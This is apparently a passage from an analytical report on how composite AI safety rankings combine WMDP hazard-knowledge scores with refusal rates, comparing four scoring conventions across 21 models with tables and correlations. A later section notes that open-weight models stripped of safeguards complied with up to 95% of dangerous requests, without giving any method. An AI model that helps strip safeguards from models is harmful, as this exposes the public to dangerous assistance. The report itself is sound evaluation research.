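| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 87.1% | 92.8% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 83.0% | 90.7% | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 87.7% | 87.4% | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 87.0% | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 86.3% | 78.9% | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.1% | 78.7% | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
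| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.6% | 75.9% | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 74.7% | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.3% | 67.5% | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 82.9% | 55.5% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 53.4% | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 77.0% | 52.4% | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.2% | 50.9% | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.3% | 46.4% | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
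| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 78.6% | 42.6% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 79.4% | 42.2% | 16 | 16 | 16 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.5% | 38.5% | 19 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.7% | 35.6% | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.4% | 33.9% | 17 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| QwQ 32B | 82.2% | 29.6% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 83.4% | 27.4% | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

The four conventions produce nearly the same ranking. Adding h and inverting it order only 10 of the 210 possible pairs differently. The six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all hosted, keep the same order under every convention. Inverting h instead of adding it lowers their totals by 22 to 25 points but changes the gap between any two of them by about three points at most.

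The convention changes which model ranks as safest, although it doesn't affect most of the ranking. Inversion moves Llama 3.1 8B from fourth to first, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning by 67.5 to 66.1. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model with the lowest WMDP score in the table and a high refusal rate. By the pairwise rule, it takes the lead once hazard knowledge has more than about 27% of the weight.

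Some of the other swaps are noise. The refusal averages of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning and Llama 3.1 405B differ by only 0.2 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.6 points, so their order would be uncertain under any convention.

### Changing the weight

The next table repeats the calculation with the hazard weight halved to one sixth and doubled to two thirds. The product formula has no such weight, so the exponent on h changes instead, giving √h(1 − p) for the halved weight and h²(1 − p) for the doubled weight. The figures are Spearman correlations between the resulting rankings.

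| Conventions compared | Weight 1/6 | Weight 1/3 | Weight 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add and omit | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.944 |
| Add and invert | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.775 |
| Add and multiply | 0.997 | 0.979 | 0.877 |
| Omit and invert | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.919 |
| Omit and multiply | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.973 |
| Invert and multiply | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.966 |

At a weight of one sixth, adding the WMDP score gives the same ranking as leaving it out, and adding and inverting it rank only 10 pairs of models differently. At two thirds, the number of pairs rises to 44. Inverting the score instead of adding it moves Qwen2.5 7B from last to 11th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 10th to 17th.

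The rankings are stable at lower weights because refusal rates differ much more than knowledge does. The standard deviation of p is 21.7 points, about five times that of h (4.3 points). Converting both to z-scores removes this difference, and the correlation between adding and inverting drops from 0.98 to 0.71 even though the nominal hazard weight is still one third. This routine-looking step has the same effect on the order as raising the hazard weight on the raw scores to about 72%, more than double its nominal value.

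The lab's own biology safety score is also more sensitive to the convention than the three-test version, because knowledge makes up half its weight and its toxicity-prediction scores range from 47.1% to 91.0%. If the lab had added its two knowledge scores instead of inverting them, the ranking would have correlated at 0.81 with the ranking from the published scores, and Llama 3.1 8B would have dropped from first to ninth.

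The chemistry ranking is also less stable. With the same three kinds of test and the same weights, the correlation between adding and inverting the knowledge score is 0.89. WMDP chemistry scores range from 53.2% to 79.4%, a wider spread than in biology, and nine of the 21 entries have refusal averages within ten points of each other. The top four places don't change, but DeepSeek-V3 falls from 13th to 20th when the index inverts its chemistry score instead of adding it.

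A smaller, newer set of results shows that adding the WMDP score can put two close models in the wrong order. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, lists WMDP under "No Preferred Direction" and does not put the best WMDP score in bold. It also gives the success rate of HarmBench attacks for the same seven models. When WMDP accuracy and the share of attacks that fail are weighted equally, all four conventions agree on the first two places but disagree on the order of the two Apertus 1.5 models. The 70B model has a slightly higher WMDP score than the 8B (56.7% against 53.5%) and a slightly higher attack success rate (29.1% against 26.5%). It is worse on both measures, yet adding the scores ranks it as safer, by 63.8 to 63.5. Omitting, inverting and multiplying all rank the 8B as safer.

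### When the choice matters little

When an index gives dangerous-knowledge scores a low weight, reversing their sign can do little to change the rankings. *Olmo 3* includes WMDP in an average of ten safety benchmarks, and reversing its sign there would change the gap between two models with typical error rates by at most five points.

Clustered scores have the same effect. In Shanghai AI Lab's biology results, 18 of the 21 entries fall between 78.6% and 87.7%, and the six hosted ones between 83.0% and 87.7%. With 1,273 questions, each score has a margin of error of about ±2 points, so WMDP scores barely distinguish the hosted models. xAI reported a score in the same range, 84%, for Grok-4.1 Thinking. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* still has a section on WMDP, next to one on VCT, but a short search found no table comparing the leading models of late 2026 on the test.

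Scores vary more when small models are included. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports WMDP biology accuracy of around 55% for a Llama 3 model with one billion parameters and about 85% for the one with 405 billion. A leaderboard that includes both will be more sensitive to the convention than one limited to frontier models. The wide range of model sizes also helps explain the very strong correlations in "Safetywashing", whose smallest model had half a billion parameters.

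Replacing WMDP with a harder test could make the choice of convention matter more. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that a simple average implicitly gives more weight to tasks on which scores have more room to rise. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* names VCT as one of the three most common publicly described tests in its review. GPT-5.6 Sol scores about 54% on VCT, which leaves far more room to rise than the top models have on WMDP. If future models spread out across that range, an index that used VCT would become more sensitive to the sign even if its stated weights stayed the same.

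### Choices that matter more

The choice of refusal test can affect a ranking much more than the sign of the WMDP score. Rankings of Shanghai AI Lab's 21 entries by SciKnowEval refusals alone and by SOSBench refusals alone have a correlation of 0.69. Gemini 2.5 Flash is 18th on the first test and sixth on the second. At a hazard weight of one third, the rankings with WMDP added and with WMDP inverted had a correlation of 0.98.

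The test date also matters. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models after a few weeks, the scores of three had changed by 12 to 28 points. By comparison, the WMDP scores in Shanghai AI Lab's biology table span 16 points.

The format of the questions also affects safety scores. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) cites work by Gringras in which scores shifted by 5 to 20 points when testers switched the same items between multiple-choice and open-ended form.

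The sign still matters despite these comparisons. A sign error is wrong however few models' ranks it changes, whereas some disagreement between refusal tests is legitimate because they measure different behavior. But someone with limited time to improve an index of hosted frontier models would probably gain more from better refusal tests than from refining how the index counts WMDP scores.

### Research on other composite rankings

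Studies of benchmarks in other fields also find that rankings depend on weights and scoring rules, though the top places do not always change. *HandWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that simulate hand movements, combines 17 metrics in six equally weighted categories. Its designers recalculated the results with equal weights for all 17 metrics, with each category left out in turn, and with each category's weight varied between one twelfth and one quarter.

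Infinitely many combinations of weights fall within those limits, but the designers only had to check 20. The gap between two models changes linearly with the weights, so it is largest and smallest at the extremes, where three categories have a weight of one quarter and the other three have one twelfth. There are 20 ways to choose the three heavier categories.

Changing the weights had different effects on the benchmark's three sets of tasks. In a separate check, the designers removed each of seven task families in turn. The leading model stayed first every time, by 2.76 to 4.47 points.

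The same method works for an index with a single hazard weight, and only the two ends of the weight's range need checking. In the inverted version of the biology index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning leads Llama 3.1 8B by 2.2 points at a weight of one sixth and trails it by 8.4 points at two thirds. Because the order changes, the index maker can't call either model safer without justifying a particular weight. *HandWorldBench* varies weights and tasks in its checks but does not reverse any metric, so an index that includes hazard knowledge would also need to test the effect of reversing that metric.

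The way an index combines scores can give one test far more influence than its stated weight suggests. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined a 498-task coding benchmark that uses the harmonic mean, in which very low scores dominate. For each submission, the ten worst tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the harmonic mean's denominator. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task accounted for 33.6%. According to the paper, penalizing such failures is reasonable, but a difference in rank may reflect a few near-zero results rather than broad performance.

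Inverted WMDP scores are low for every capable model, so they would dominate a harmonic mean in the same way. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, the three components would be 0.129 for inverted WMDP and 0.899 and 0.956 for refusals. WMDP would account for about 78% of the denominator, although its nominal weight is one third. The model would rank seventh, compared with second under an ordinary average with WMDP inverted.

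Including several similar tests can also tilt a ranking. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) observes that benchmark designers typically choose weights arbitrarily, and that adding many near-copies of one task unfairly favors models that do well on it. It proposes basing weights on how similar the tasks are, so that near-copies don't multiply a task's influence. An index that listed WMDP's three subjects separately could use this approach to avoid tripling the weight of hazard knowledge, if models' scores on the three subjects proved similar enough.

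Missing results are a further problem because they alter the weights each model receives, an effect that *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) analyzes. If a developer withholds a WMDP score, the model's total is based only on refusals, while other models' totals also include hazard knowledge. Under inversion, withholding the score would usually help a capable model with good refusals, because its inverted WMDP score would have been its lowest component.

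### Open-weight models without their safeguards

The stable rankings above assume that people use the models with their refusals intact. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reports that the original Llama 3 models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, but that versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed the models' accuracy on WMDP biology.

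Fifteen of Shanghai AI Lab's 21 entries are open-weight. Their ranking by refusals has a correlation of only 0.03 with their ranking by inverted WMDP alone, which is the order that remains once an attacker removes all refusals. Llama 3.1 405B falls from second of 15 to 14th, and DeepSeek-R1 from fourth to last. For anyone deciding which weights to release, the choice between omitting and inverting the score can therefore reorder almost the whole table. The differences in knowledge are modest, though, since all but the three lowest-scoring open-weight entries are within eight points of each other.

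### Which order tracks harm

Re-ranking can show how much a convention matters, but not which convention is right. Deciding that would require evidence of how much each model actually helps someone cause harm, which the available studies don't provide. Shanghai AI Lab notes that GPT-4 answered 60–75% of WMDP questions correctly, while earlier studies of a range of models found no significant advantage over using the internet alone. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which access to mid-2025 models did not statistically significantly improve novices' overall performance on laboratory tasks relevant to virology. Novices with access showed signs of improvement on some individual steps, but so many participants in both groups failed to complete the work that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

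A model's rank is also a poor guide to how much danger it adds when other models will answer what it refuses. Marshall and colleagues found that the pooled answers of six permissive models covered only nine more hazardous BioTIER questions than DeepSeek-V3.1 answered alone.

Even good data on harm might not settle the choice between conventions. When two rankings have a correlation of 0.98, almost any measure of harm would fit both about equally well. It would be more useful to study pairs that the conventions rank differently, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. Researchers could give each model to a comparable group of novices, measure how far each group got on a harmless substitute for a dangerous task, and repeat the test with refusals removed. If the Llama group made less progress in both conditions, that would favor inversion for this pair. If the Claude group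 made less progress with refusals in place but more without them, the ranking would have to depend on who controls the weights.
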